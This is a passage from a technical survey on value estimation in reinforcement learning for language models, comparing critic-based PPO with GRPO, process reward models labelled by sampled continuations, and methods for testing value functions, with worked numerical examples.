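A strongly negative explained variance is informative whether the targets are observed outcomes or bootstrapped estimates. *T1* (2026), which trains a model to carry out long tasks in a computer terminal, reports an explained variance of −39 in an early run, meaning the errors had 40 times the variance of the targets. Doubling the critic's learning rate, from 10 to 20 times the policy's, raised the explained variance to 0.11.

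#### Adjusting λ to the length of the answer

With a fixed λ, the outcome has less weight in the first token's training target when the answer is longer. At λ = 0.99, that weight is 0.37 for an answer of 100 tokens and practically zero for one of 5,000. *Length-adaptive* estimation instead sets λ = 1 − 1/(αL), where L is the length of the answer and α is a constant. The outcome's weight at the first token is then about e^(−1/α) for any long answer.

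In the small test, the model fitted the training problems fastest with λ = 0.99, but its accuracy on unseen competition problems peaked early and then declined. With λ = 1, accuracy did not decline in this way, but the model learned more slowly. Qi and colleagues found the best compromise at α = 0.4, which gives the outcome a weight of about 0.08 at the first token. For an answer of 5,000 tokens, this setting makes λ = 0.9995.

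Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, also found a clear gain from a λ just below 1. On a set of reasoning puzzles, λ = 0.999888 led to significantly higher rewards than λ = 1. With that value, the outcome still has a weight of 40% at the first of 8,192 tokens. They argue that previous comparisons missed this range. The developers of DeepSeek-R1, the model that did most to popularise training without a critic, reported results only for 0.95 and 1. At 0.95, the outcome's weight is below 0.0001 after 200 tokens, so their comparison provides little evidence about mild bootstrapping.

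### Values that flatten within an answer

Training on outcomes removes the bias from the critic's target but does not guarantee an accurate critic. Li and colleagues estimated the value at 19 points in each of 64 answers by a four-billion-parameter model, sampling 128 to 256 continuations from each point. These estimates often rose or fell sharply from one point to the next, while the critic's predictions hardly changed. Li and colleagues call this *value flattening*.

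Wang and colleagues tested whether PPO's critic could predict if the value would rise or fall between two points in an answer. It did no better than chance, with an accuracy of 50.34% early in training and 45.91% at the end.

Li and colleagues propose two causes. The first is that all T prefixes of an answer share one outcome R. If the critic's predictions are v₁, …, v_T, with mean v̄, then

average of (v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + variance of the predictions within the answer

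On any single answer, moving the predictions toward their mean reduces the loss. For a right answer, predictions of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 have an average squared error of 0.22, while a constant prediction of 0.6 has an error of 0.16.

The target is still unbiased, so with enough answers the critic would learn the true values. The pressure towards flatness matters when the critic has too few independent outcomes to learn which prefixes differ in value, which is usual when each long prefix occurs only once.

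The second cause is redundancy. Neighbouring prefixes differ by one token, and Li and colleagues found that they produce nearly the same update to the critic. A 5,000-token answer therefore contributes thousands of updates in much the same direction, all based on one outcome. AlphaGo's developers kept only one position per game because of the same problem.

Li and colleagues' remedy is similar. They train the critic at only three points in each answer, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through, with a fourth near the end of long answers. This reduced the critic's squared error, measured around each answer's mean, by 36%, 11% and 21% at the three points. The trained models also improved on seven sets of mathematics problems:

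| Model | PPO | GRPO | PPO with a sparsely trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 37.6% | 39.3% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.5% | 47.9% | 50.5% |

A further test suggests that the two causes do not matter equally. With three randomly chosen points per answer, the smaller model scored only 36.6%, slightly below ordinary PPO. Random points also limit the pressure towards flatness to three predictions, so reducing that pressure cannot be enough on its own. The improvement seems to have come from good spacing, or from reliable coverage of the later part of the answer.

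Wang and colleagues instead changed the form of the critic, which still trains on outcomes alone. By Bayes' rule, each new token multiplies the odds of success by its probability in answers that succeed divided by its probability in answers that fail. A prefix with a value of 0.6 has odds of 1.5. A token twice as likely in an answer that succeeds as in one that fails doubles the odds to 3, raising the value to 0.75. These changes add up on a logarithmic scale, so the critic outputs one number per token, and the running total determines the value.

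The models trained with this critic scored 7.0 and 8.4 points higher than those trained with ordinary PPO. But in a controlled comparison with a fixed policy, the new critic predicted the direction of change correctly only 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for an ordinary critic with the same loss. This improvement is small relative to the gains in score, so part of those gains may come from other differences, such as a more accurate overall level of prediction.

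### How batch size and task length change the comparison

Comparisons between PPO and GRPO often use a single batch size (the number of answers per update). In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) varied the batch size across more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. All the methods used the same policy update rule and differed mainly in how they calculated advantages.

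Their theory carries the trade-off between bias and variance over to the direction of an update. Let c be the cosine of the angle between a method's average gradient and the true one, so that c = 1 means no error in direction. Let ν be the method's noise relative to the size of its average gradient. With B answers per batch, the expected cosine is approximately

c / √(1 + ν/B)

A larger batch reduces the noise but cannot raise the cosine above c. Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, and GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 1,000.

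| Answers per batch | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| 1,500 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

Wei and colleagues tested the formula on simulated control tasks, where they could average about two million episodes to get a reference gradient. The formula closely predicted the measured cosines. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, PPO's average gradient was less accurate than GRPO's at all 90 checkpoints, but its noise was lower at 66 of them.

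Every critic was trained on outcomes, and the policy was trained using length-adaptive λ with three settings of α. These settings give the outcome a weight of nearly zero, 0.14 or 0.51 at the first step. The table shows the batch size at and above which GRPO matched or outperformed PPO.

| Task | Weight near 0 | Weight 0.14 | Weight 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 steps | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 |
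| Pendulum, 200 steps | GRPO leads from 65,536 | Tie from 65,536 | Tie from 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 steps | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 200 steps | Tie from 256 | PPO still ahead | PPO still ahead |
| Mathematics, one answer | GRPO leads from 1,024 | Tie from 1,024 | Tie from 256 |
| Terminal tasks, up to 64 turns | Not tested | Tie from 2,048 | Tie from 2,048 |

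In mathematics, the best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16. In the terminal tasks, it led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, but all the methods were within 0.6 points of each other at 2,048. The critic helps more in longer tasks because a single final reward has to guide more decisions, which makes GRPO's gradient noisier. In HalfCheetah, GRPO's ν rose from 144 with 5 steps to 4,032 with 200 steps.

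The critic also adds computation, and whether PPO needed less in total than GRPO depended on the batch size. In the terminal tasks, PPO with a batch of 128 matched GRPO with a batch of 512 while using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At a batch size of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less computation.

The control experiments isolate the effect of task length, but the two language-model settings differ in many ways besides length, and each terminal result comes from a single training run. Wei and colleagues also gave their critics information that the policy did not have, such as reference solutions, so a critic without it might do worse.

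### Critics that see the answer or reason before judging

A critic is needed only during training, so it can take inputs that must be hidden from the policy. A reference answer is a legitimate input because it does not depend on the token being evaluated. It does not change the value of a prefix, but it can make that value much easier to compute. For example, a critic given the solution to a Sudoku can evaluate a half-filled grid by comparing the two, while an ordinary critic has to work out whether the grid still has a solution.

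Venkatraman and colleagues tested such *privileged* critics with λ = 1 for both critic and policy, so the extra information could help only by reducing noise. The privileged critic led to higher rewards than an ordinary one in all four comparisons, and the gain was largest in Sudoku. For tasks without a reference solution, they showed the critic the other answers in the group and their rewards. When the task was to predict what programs do, this critic did better than the group average, while an ordinary critic did slightly worse.

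The benefit depends on the task. Qi and colleagues found that reference answers sped up learning on 40,300 mathematics problems. On their small set of 1,460 problems, accuracy on unseen problems rose faster but peaked earlier, a sign of overfitting. When a language model graded open-ended answers against a list of criteria, showing the list to the critic improved the critic's explained variance but not the trained policy.

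Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, argue that ordinary critics use too little computation to estimate values well, since they must produce each estimate in one pass through the network. They trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed model, ten times at each size. The larger critics were no more accurate, and results at every size varied widely between runs.

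Their alternative is a *generative critic*, a language model that reasons in writing about the partial answer and then gives a score from 0 to 10. Its accuracy improved steadily with size. Its mean squared error was 0.053 on problems like those in training, compared with 0.067 for an ordinary critic, and 0.025 on harder competition problems, compared with 0.052. Given eight possible next steps, it picked the best one 33% of the time, compared with 20% for the ordinary critic and 12.5% for guessing.

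GPT-5, prompted to estimate values without being trained for the task, had an error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for a trained critic with eight billion parameters. GPT-5 may judge the mathematics better, but general ability was not enough because the value depends on how often a particular weaker model will succeed from a given point.

Policies trained with the generative critic averaged 51.9% on six mathematics tests, a modest gain over 50.4% with an ordinary critic and 50.2% with GRPO. Each iteration used about 2.1 times the resources of standard PPO.

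A task with a fast simulator may not need a learned critic. *ProAct* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to play games such as 2048 and Sokoban, and estimates a position's value by playing it out many times with random moves. The model takes three to six seconds per move, which is too slow for it to play out the positions itself. Random playouts take little compute and give an estimate with little noise, but they estimate the random policy's value, so a position that only a careful player can rescue gets a very low estimate.

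### Whether critics are worth having

The case against using a critic is that one as large as the model roughly doubles the memory and compute needed for optimisation, and that an ordinary one brought little or no benefit in several of the experiments above. It improved on GRPO by 0.2 points in Shan and colleagues' tests and did worse than the group average in Venkatraman and colleagues' Sudoku task.

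Choi and colleagues show that a linear predictor fitted to the model's own activations can give a useful value estimate without a second large network. The activations are available with almost no extra computation. On 17 tests, the method averaged 58.1% with one model and 49.9% with another, compared with 56.8% and 48.0% for DAPO, a strong version of GRPO. On mathematics, it scored 50.1%, slightly better than the 49.3% for PPO with a full critic. The predictor estimates only the value of the problem as a whole, so these gains do not come from judging individual steps.

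The argument for critics starts with the drawbacks of sampling a group of answers for each problem. If the number of answers per batch is fixed, sampling eight per problem leaves room for only an eighth as many problems as sampling one. Choi and colleagues prove that this cannot reduce the variance of the gradient if the baseline stays the same. In their experiments, a method that used just one other answer as the baseline scored 56.4% and 48.3%, about the same as DAPO with eight answers per problem. Such a baseline is extremely noisy because it is always 0 or 1, but the greater variety of problems made up for the noise. Training with groups also has to wait for the slowest answer in each group.

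A critic makes it practical to train with one answer per problem. Qi and colleagues compared their full recipe, which does this, with Dr. GRPO, which used 16 answers per problem. Both methods used the same total number of answers. The critic-based method did better with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and with one of two 30-billion-parameter models, and about equally well with the other. The comparison did not account for the extra computation the critic requires.

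Venkatraman and colleagues combine the critic and the group average, so there is no need to choose between them in advance. Their baseline is a weighted average of the critic's value and the mean reward of the other answers in the group. The weight on the critic starts at 0, and after each batch they move it towards the weight that would have best predicted that batch's outcomes. They apply the new weight only to the next batch, so that no answer influences its own baseline. This baseline did better than the critic alone on all four tasks and better than the group average on two, but it did worse than the group average on Sudoku.

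All these methods still run every answer to the end. *Trust the Critic More* (Wen, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) does not, and it makes the strongest case yet for bootstrapping in language models. The method cuts a stored answer at a random point, samples a group of continuations of up to 10,000 tokens each, and uses the critic to score the point where each continuation stops. A continuation's advantage is its score minus the group's average. This is the λ = 0 estimate, which uses no observed outcome, applied to long stretches of text instead of single tokens.

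A four-billion-parameter model was trained on olympiad proofs, with a limit of 50,000 tokens per answer. Its score on a set of olympiad-level proof problems peaked at 20.6%, compared with 18.5% for GRPO, and it passed GRPO's peak using 2.5 times less computation to generate text.

The method uses the critic's estimates as targets for a problem only once the critic's recent error is small, both overall and on that problem, and the model has solved the problem at least once. Until then, it runs the continuations to the end and uses their outcomes as targets. Even afterwards, it normally completes the continuations for a quarter of the problems that meet these conditions, so that it can keep measuring the critic's error. When Wen and colleagues removed the problem-by-problem check, progress stalled early. It also stalled earlier with stretches of 2,000 tokens, over which the value has less room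 to change and the critic's errors matter more.

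## Labelling reasoning steps by sampled continuations

When a critic learns from outcomes, every step of an answer shares one result. With extra computation, each step can have its own results, because a language model can resume writing from any point in an answer. If a model completes the same partial solution several times, the fraction of completions that reach the right answer estimates the value at that point. Researchers often also use this fraction to label the latest step as correct or incorrect, but it is much less suited to that purpose.

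### The procedure

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang et al., 2023) sets out the procedure that many later studies follow. The procedure needs a worked solution, usually written by a model, to a problem with a known answer.

1. Cut the solution into steps, for example at every blank line.
2. After each step, give a model the problem and the solution so far, and sample K continuations to the end. This model, the *completer*, need not be the one that wrote the solution.
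3. Check each final answer and count the successes.
4. Label the step. A *soft label* is the share of continuations that succeed. A *hard label* is 1 if any of them succeeds and 0 if none does.
5. Train a network to predict the label from the problem and the solution up to that step.

The trained network is a *process reward model* (PRM). An outcome reward model, by contrast, gives a single score to the whole solution.

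Suppose K = 8 continuations are sampled after each of four steps, and 6, 7, 1 and 0 of them reach the correct answer. The soft labels are 0.75, 0.875, 0.125 and 0, which suggests that the error is in the third step. The hard labels are 1, 1, 1 and 0, which put the first error in the fourth step.

Using K = 8, Peiyi Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions to school and competition problems. They used PRMs trained on these labels to pick the best of many solutions and to reward each step during PPO. PPO with step rewards raised a seven-billion-parameter model's score on competition problems from 28.6% to 33.0%, while PPO with an outcome reward model raised it to 31.3%.

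PRMs can also learn from human labels. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that some researchers use "PRM" for a model that estimates the chance of eventual success, but the paper uses it for a model that judges whether each step is correct.

### Success chance and validity

The chance of success is the value of the partial solution under the completer's policy, so it depends on which completer is used. Whether a step is valid depends only on the text, because a valid step is one that is true and follows from what came before. A partial solution can therefore have a high chance of success after an invalid step, or a low chance after a valid one.

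If the completer solves a hard problem 10% of the time, a valid first step that leaves this chance unchanged gets a soft label that averages 0.1. If a solution to an easy problem contains an arithmetic slip that the completer corrects in 70% of its continuations, the soft label for the slip averages 0.7, far higher than the label for the valid step. With K = 8, the hard rule labels the valid step as wrong with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%, and labels the slip as valid more than 99.9% of the time.

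Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, show a real example of each error. A PRM trained on continuation labels gave only 40 out of 100 to a step that correctly converted 212 from base 3 to 23. It gave 89 to a step that treated 481 as prime, although 481 is 13 × 37. (These are the PRM's scores, not the counts behind its training labels, so sampling may not be the only cause.)

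The labels of 0.1 and 0.7 are sound estimates of value. Each continuation is an independent sample of the outcome, so the soft label equals the completer's value on average for any K, provided that the checker is right and the continuations run to the end. But the same labels are biased as measures of validity. If valid steps score 1 and invalid steps score 0, the valid step's label is 0.9 too low and the invalid step's label is 0.7 too high. Sampling more continuations doesn't remove these biases, because it only brings the estimates closer to 0.1 and 0.7.

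Whether to estimate a step's value or its validity depends on the use. Someone checking a proof needs to know whether each step is valid, regardless of how any model would continue from it. For training a policy to reach right answers, the right target is the value under that policy, because a mistake that the policy reliably corrects does little harm. Peiyi Wang and colleagues sampled continuations from LLemma-7B but used PPO to train LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B, so their labels estimated the value under a different policy from the ones they trained.

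The distinction also affects how to combine step scores into a score for a whole solution. If each score is the probability that a step is valid given the steps before it, multiplying the scores makes sense. If each is a chance of success, the latest score already takes the earlier steps into account. A solution with a 0.6 chance of success after each of three steps has a 0.6 chance overall, not 0.6³ ≈ 0.22. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) report results consistent with this in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. For PRMs trained on continuations, the last score picked better solutions than the product or the minimum did. For PRMs trained on judgements by people or by a language model, the product and the minimum picked better solutions than the last score.

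### What eight continuations can show

The standard error of a soft label is √(p(1 − p)/K), where p is the success rate and K is the number of continuations. With p = 0.5 and K = 8 it is about 0.18, and reducing it to 0.05 would take 100 continuations. Finding the step that lowered the success rate is harder still, because it requires comparing two noisy labels. If a step lowers the success rate from 0.6 to 0.4, the measured drop with K = 8 has a standard error of about 0.24, which is larger than the true drop of 0.2.

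Hard labels have a different problem. The table shows how often the hard rule labels a step valid, whether or not it is.

| Success rate after the step | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 16 | K = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 15% | 28% | 73% |
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 94% | 99.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With a larger K, more valid steps in hard problems get labelled correct, but so do more wrong steps, because the completer occasionally repairs the error. Peiyi Wang and colleagues checked hard labels against 160 steps they had labelled by hand. Accuracy reached 86% with four continuations and then fell as K grew, which they attributed to false positives. Those steps came from grade-school problems, where a capable completer's success rate is probably a better guide to a step's validity than it is on hard problems.

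Requiring more than one success would exclude some lucky repairs, but the valid step with a 10% success rate would be mislabelled 81% of the time instead of 43%. When Zhang and colleagues raised the threshold in increments of one eighth, their PRMs got steadily worse.

The chance of mislabelling a valid step also grows with the number of steps. If a solution begins with five valid steps that each leave the success rate at 10%, there is a 94% chance that at least one of them gets a hard label of 0 with K = 8. Zhang and colleagues drop every step after the first 0, so one mistaken 0 also removes any valid steps that follow it.

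### Comparisons with human and model judgements

Xie and colleagues compared hard labels with those in PRM800K, a collection of solutions whose steps people have labelled. Across seven completers, the hard labels were right for only 61% to 67% of steps. Using a stronger completer did not ensure more accurate labels. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, reached 63%, while one with 1.5 billion reached 66%.

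In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) had two completers label the same 1,000 solutions. The hard labels agreed on 79% of steps, and on a smaller share in longer solutions. The researchers take this as evidence that the labels are unreliable. The disagreement does show this if the labels are meant to judge whether a step is valid, since validity cannot depend on the completer. But if the labels are meant to estimate a step's value, they may differ because the completers are different policies. Sampling noise also contributes. With K = 8 and a 10% success rate, one completer run twice on the same step would give the same label only 51% of the time. Labelling the solutions twice with the same completer would have shown how much of the disagreement was noise.

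Whether continuation labels place the first error too early or too late depends on the problem. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared these labels with ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step. Labels that placed the error too early came mostly from problems the completer seldom solved. With a strong completer, labels that placed it too late came mostly from problems it usually solved, where it could correct the mistake.

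Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on trained PRMs. They labelled 860,000 solutions by continuations with K = 8, then labelled the same solutions again with a 72-billion-parameter language model as judge. They trained one PRM on each set of labels and a third on PRM800K. The F1 score in the table is the harmonic mean of how often the PRM locates the first error in a flawed ProcessBench solution and how often it accepts a flawless one. The last column gives the share of right answers when the PRM picks one of eight solutions.

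| Source of labels | Training examples | F1 | Flawless olympiad solutions accepted | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 41.3% | 65.9% |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 97.1% | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 87.3% | 64.9% |

The PRM trained on continuations reported an error in 59% of the flawless olympiad solutions. This would be expected if its training data included many valid but difficult steps labelled 0. But on grade-school problems, it had the highest F1 of the three. The comparison with human labels is less controlled than the one with the judge, because PRM800K contains different solutions.

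The order reverses when the task is to pick a solution with the right answer, where predicting success helps. The differences are small, though, and a simple majority vote among the eight answers scored 66.2%, higher than all three PRMs.

A step's correctness and its chance of leading to the right answer differ most clearly in solutions that reach the right answer through a flawed step. On such cases in ProcessBench, a process reward model trained on the *Math-Shepherd* labels found the error 3.8% of the time, compared with 38.2% for one trained on human labels.

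### The cost of labelling

Yang and colleagues used about 23,040 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips to label nearly a million steps with K = 8 continuations each, or about 83 GPU-seconds per step and ten per continuation. Their solutions were long, averaging over 5,000 tokens on one set of competition problems, and each continuation had to run to the end.

Having OpenAI's o1 read and judge each step gave better results than labelling steps by sampled continuations. Human reviewers accepted 96.3% of o1's judgements but only 66.8% of GPT-4o's, so this method depends heavily on the judge. When a process reward model picked one of 64 solutions, the answer was right 78.6% of the time after training on o1's labels and 76.0% after training on continuation labels for the same solutions.

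Continuation labelling can take much less computation if the aim is only to find the first error. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses a binary search, which tests a step near the middle of the solution, then looks later if it passes and earlier if it fails. The search starts earlier on hard problems, where errors tend to come sooner, and samples more continuations when successes are rare. This reduced computation by 64% compared with testing the steps in order, but one wrong label can send the search to the wrong part of the solution.

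Ding and colleagues reduce computation further by sampling continuations only for solutions with wrong answers to problems the model usually solves. With a 1.5-billion-parameter completer, they built a training set of 101,000 examples in 174 GPU-hours.

### Attempts to correct the labels

One correction divides the success rate after a step by the success rate from the problem alone. Sun and colleagues label a step valid if this ratio exceeds 0.5, a threshold they chose after comparing ratios with human labels for 1,000 steps. They weight the continuations by the model's token probabilities when computing success rates. Ding and colleagues use the ratio itself, capped at 1, as a soft label for the last steps before the apparent error.

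In the hard problem above, the valid step has a ratio of 0.1/0.1 = 1 and passes. But if the completer solves the easy problem 90% of the time, the slip has a ratio of 0.7/0.9 = 0.78 and also passes, because the ratio adjusts for the problem's difficulty but not for the completer correcting the error.

To keep repaired errors from being labelled as correct steps, Xie and colleagues have a language model read each successful continuation. If the continuation explicitly corrects the step being labelled, they count it as a failure for that step. This raised label accuracy to between 67% and 71%. They then train a process reward model (PRM), replace any label that differs sharply from the PRM's prediction with that prediction, and train again. This is a form of bootstrapping, so errors that the labels and the PRM share will remain.

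Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the continuation labels and the judge agreed on where the first error was. This kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions and led to roughly the same F1 as using all the judge's labels. They trained their final PRM on 1.5 million filtered examples.

The table compares PRMs with seven billion parameters.

| Labels | Training examples | F1 | Olympiad errors located | Flawless olympiad solutions accepted |
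|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations only (Xie and colleagues) | 128,000 | 30.4 | 12.6% | 60.1% |
| Repairs counted as failures (Xie and colleagues) | 128,000 | 44.3 | 22.5% | 61.2% |
| Same, then relabelled by the PRM (Xie and colleagues) | 128,000 | 57.4 | 35.8% | 60.5% |
| Ratio to starting success rate (Ding and colleagues) | 197,000 | 59.1 | 44.2% | 47.8% |
| Agreement with a judge (Zhang and colleagues) | 1,500,000 | 73.5 | 55.7% | 85.5% |

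Two of the methods scored higher than the 56.5 achieved with human labels, without using a very large judge. But on olympiad problems, Xie and colleagues' PRM improved only by locating more errors. It still rejected about 40% of flawless solutions, and Ding and colleagues' PRM rejected more than half. Only the method with a strong judge largely avoided such rejections, probably because a judge can recognise a valid step in a problem that the completer cannot finish.

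Other work still predicts the chance of success but tries to handle the noise in the sampled shares better. Like noise in outcomes, this noise does not bias a PRM by itself. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a PRM to predict a distribution over the success rate, with a mean μ and a concentration κ. The training loss is based on the probability this distribution gives to the observed number of successes out of 16. The distribution's standard deviation is √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)), so a prediction of 0.8 has an uncertainty of 0.2 if κ = 3 and 0.05 if κ = 63. When picking one of 16 solutions, this PRM was 1.3 to 3.4 points more accurate on average than one trained on the plain shares. Its selection rule also penalised solutions with many uncertain steps, so the improvement may not come from the training loss.

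Choosing cleaner data can help more than adding data. In *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 565,000 solutions to problems with images. The solutions contained 3.17 million steps, each with a hard label based on 16 continuations. These labels marked under 4% of the steps as wrong. The researchers selected solutions that had both steps labelled valid and steps labelled wrong, and in which continuations from the steps labelled valid had high success rates. A model trained on a tenth of the data, chosen this way, matched one trained on the full set in tests against human step labels.

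Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, learn step validity from final answers alone, without continuations. They take the *Math-Shepherd* solutions, discard the step labels, and assume that a solution is wrong exactly when at least one step is wrong. Their PRM predicts the probability that an error has occurred by each step. They train it so that a weighted average of these probabilities, favouring the highest, matches whether the whole solution is wrong. Using only the highest probability failed because the PRM learned to judge only the end of the solution. Jia and colleagues report better results than other methods that need only final answers, including continuation labels. However, their assumption fails when a solution reaches the right answer despite a wrong step. Zhang and colleagues checked solutions with right answers by hand and found errors in a substantial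 share of them, and the share grew with the difficulty of the problems.

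## Testing a value estimate without the true value

A person can check a step in a solution by reading it, but a single attempt cannot confirm or refute a predicted success rate of 0.6. Testing a value function's accuracy therefore requires other evidence. The easiest evidence to collect is whether the function's predictions agree with one another, but it is also the easiest to misinterpret.

### Why a small TD error proves little

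A small TD error, which every training run with TD learning records, does not show that a value estimate is accurate. Suppose a game lasts 60 moves with no reward before the end, and a network predicts 0.5 for every position. The TD error is zero on the first 59 moves, because successive predictions are equal, and 0.5 in size on the last move, whoever wins. The mean squared TD error is therefore 0.25/60, or about 0.004, even though the network gives winning and losing positions the same value.

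A perfect value function has the same mean squared TD error as the constant. With true values, the squared TD errors in a game add up, on average, to the variance of the outcome, which is 0.25 if the two sides have equal chances, so the mean is again 0.25/60. The average does not show that the perfect function's TD errors occur on the moves that decide the game, while the constant's all occur at the end.

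Some wrong predictions score better than the true values. Suppose a game starts in state A and moves with equal probability to state B, from which the player always wins, or to state C, from which the player always loses.

| Predictions for A, B and C | Squared TD error, first move | Squared TD error, second move | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 1, 0 (the true values) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
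| 0.5, 0.75, 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

The predictions for B and C in the last row are not extreme enough, which halves the average by splitting one large jump into two small ones. Squared TD error favours predictions that change smoothly, even when the position has changed abruptly.

van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, give the general reason. The *Bellman error* of a state is the gap between its prediction and the average of its TD targets. The mean squared TD error is the mean squared Bellman error plus the average variance of the target. In the table, the variance accounts for all of the true values' score, half of the last row's and none of the constant's. It depends on the predictions under test, so it does not cancel when one compares two value functions.

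An unbiased estimate of the squared Bellman error requires two next states sampled independently from the same state. The product of the two TD errors then averages to the squared Bellman error. A simulator that can restart from any state can supply such pairs, but a record of past games rarely contains them.

### Why a small Bellman error is not enough

Even a perfectly measured Bellman error can be a poor guide. Substituting the true values into its definition gives

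Bellman error of s = value error of s − γ × average value error of the next state

Value errors with the same sign at successive states partly cancel in the Bellman error. With γ = 0.99, a value function that is 1 too high everywhere has a Bellman error of only 0.01. If its errors were +1 or −1 at random, the typical Bellman error would be about 1. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) proves that with this discount factor, an average absolute Bellman error of 1 can accompany an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

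They also measured the mismatch on simulated robots. The physics and the policy had no randomness, so the TD error equalled the Bellman error, and running the policy gave the true values. They compared two methods. One minimised the squared Bellman error directly, and the other, *fitted Q-evaluation*, moved its predictions towards targets from a fixed copy of the network. The table shows both methods' results for a simulated humanoid, with value errors given as fractions of the average true value.

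| Source of the training data | Direct method: squared Bellman error | Direct method: value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: squared Bellman error | Fitted Q-evaluation: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| The policy with a little noise (0.1) | 0.53 | 0.69 | 137.83 | 0.03 |
| The policy with much noise (0.5) | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

In the last row, the direct method's Bellman error is almost 7,000 times smaller, but its value error is six times larger. Missing data make this possible. Suppose all rewards are zero, and the records include a move from one state to a second but no move out of the second. With γ = 0.99, predicting 99 for the first state and 100 for the second gives a Bellman error of zero, although both true values are 0. Data collected with noisy versions of the policy have many such gaps, because those versions rarely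 take the actions the policy itself would take next.

When Fujimoto and colleagues compared value functions trained by the same method and tested them on data from the policy itself, the Bellman error correlated strongly with the value error. Bellman error may therefore be a reasonable way to track progress within one training method, but not to compare different methods.

Results on using the Bellman error to choose policies are mixed. *Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?* (Geist, Piot and Pietquin, 2016) found that minimising the Bellman error was generally a much worse way to improve a policy than directly maximising its average value. *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection* (Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues, 2023) identified conditions under which the Bellman error selects good policies, and obtained strong results on Atari games by estimating it more accurately. Choosing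 a good policy is easier than estimating values accurately, however, because a value function can rank policies correctly even when all the values it gives them are wrong.

#### Tournaments between candidates

When the only data come from a policy other than the one under evaluation, fresh outcomes are not available. One can still choose among several value functions without the variance problem by averaging the TD errors before taking the magnitude. The true value function's TD errors average zero from any state, and they still average zero after each is multiplied by a function of the current state.

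*Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the candidate value functions as the multipliers and chooses the candidate whose worst average is smallest. Van der Laan and colleagues instead multiply by the differences between candidates, with a penalty for large differences. In the game above, the constant and the true values differ by 0.5 at B and at C. Without the penalty, multiplying by this difference gives the constant an average of 0.125 in size and the true values an average of exactly zero.

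On a simulated hopping robot, van der Laan and colleagues' simpler version often picked a more accurate candidate than Liu and colleagues' method did. But the guarantee is relative to the best candidate available, so the selected candidate will still be poor if all of them are.

### Ranking two estimators with fresh outcomes

When the policy can play new games, their results give a much better test. As in training on outcomes, the expected squared error of a prediction c when the true value is v equals the variance of the outcome plus (v − c)². The variance does not depend on c, so it cancels when we subtract one estimator's average squared error from another's, which does not happen with the squared TD error.

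Suppose two networks predict 0.65 and 0.70 for a position whose true value is 0.60. Their expected squared errors against outcomes are 0.2425 and 0.25, a difference of only 0.0075. In any one game, the second network's squared error minus the first's is

(outcome − 0.70)² − (outcome − 0.65)² = 0.0675 − 0.1 × outcome

Suppose the true probability of winning from a position is 0.6, and two value estimates put it at 0.70 and 0.65. Each estimate is scored by its squared error against the game's outcome, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The first estimate's squared error minus the second's is −0.0325 after a win and 0.0675 after a loss, so the expected difference is 0.0075. The standard deviation of the difference is 0.1 × √0.24, or about 0.049, and its average over n independent games has a standard error of 0.049/√n. The expected difference therefore equals two standard errors when n =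 (2 × 0.049/0.0075)², or about 170 games.

The better network will come out ahead in about 98% of such tests, but the observed gap will exceed two standard errors only about half the time. It would take about 680 games to make a gap of more than two standard errors nearly certain.

Both networks must be scored on the same games. If each had its own set, the luck in the two sets would not cancel, and each network would need about 4,300 games for the same precision.

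The number of games depends on how far the true value lies from the midpoint between the two predictions, which here is 0.675. It does not depend on how far apart the predictions are. Predictions of 0.55 and 0.66 are further apart, but their midpoint is 0.605, so about 38,000 games are needed to find out which is closer to 0.60. (Little depends on the answer, since one is off by 0.05 and the other by 0.06.)

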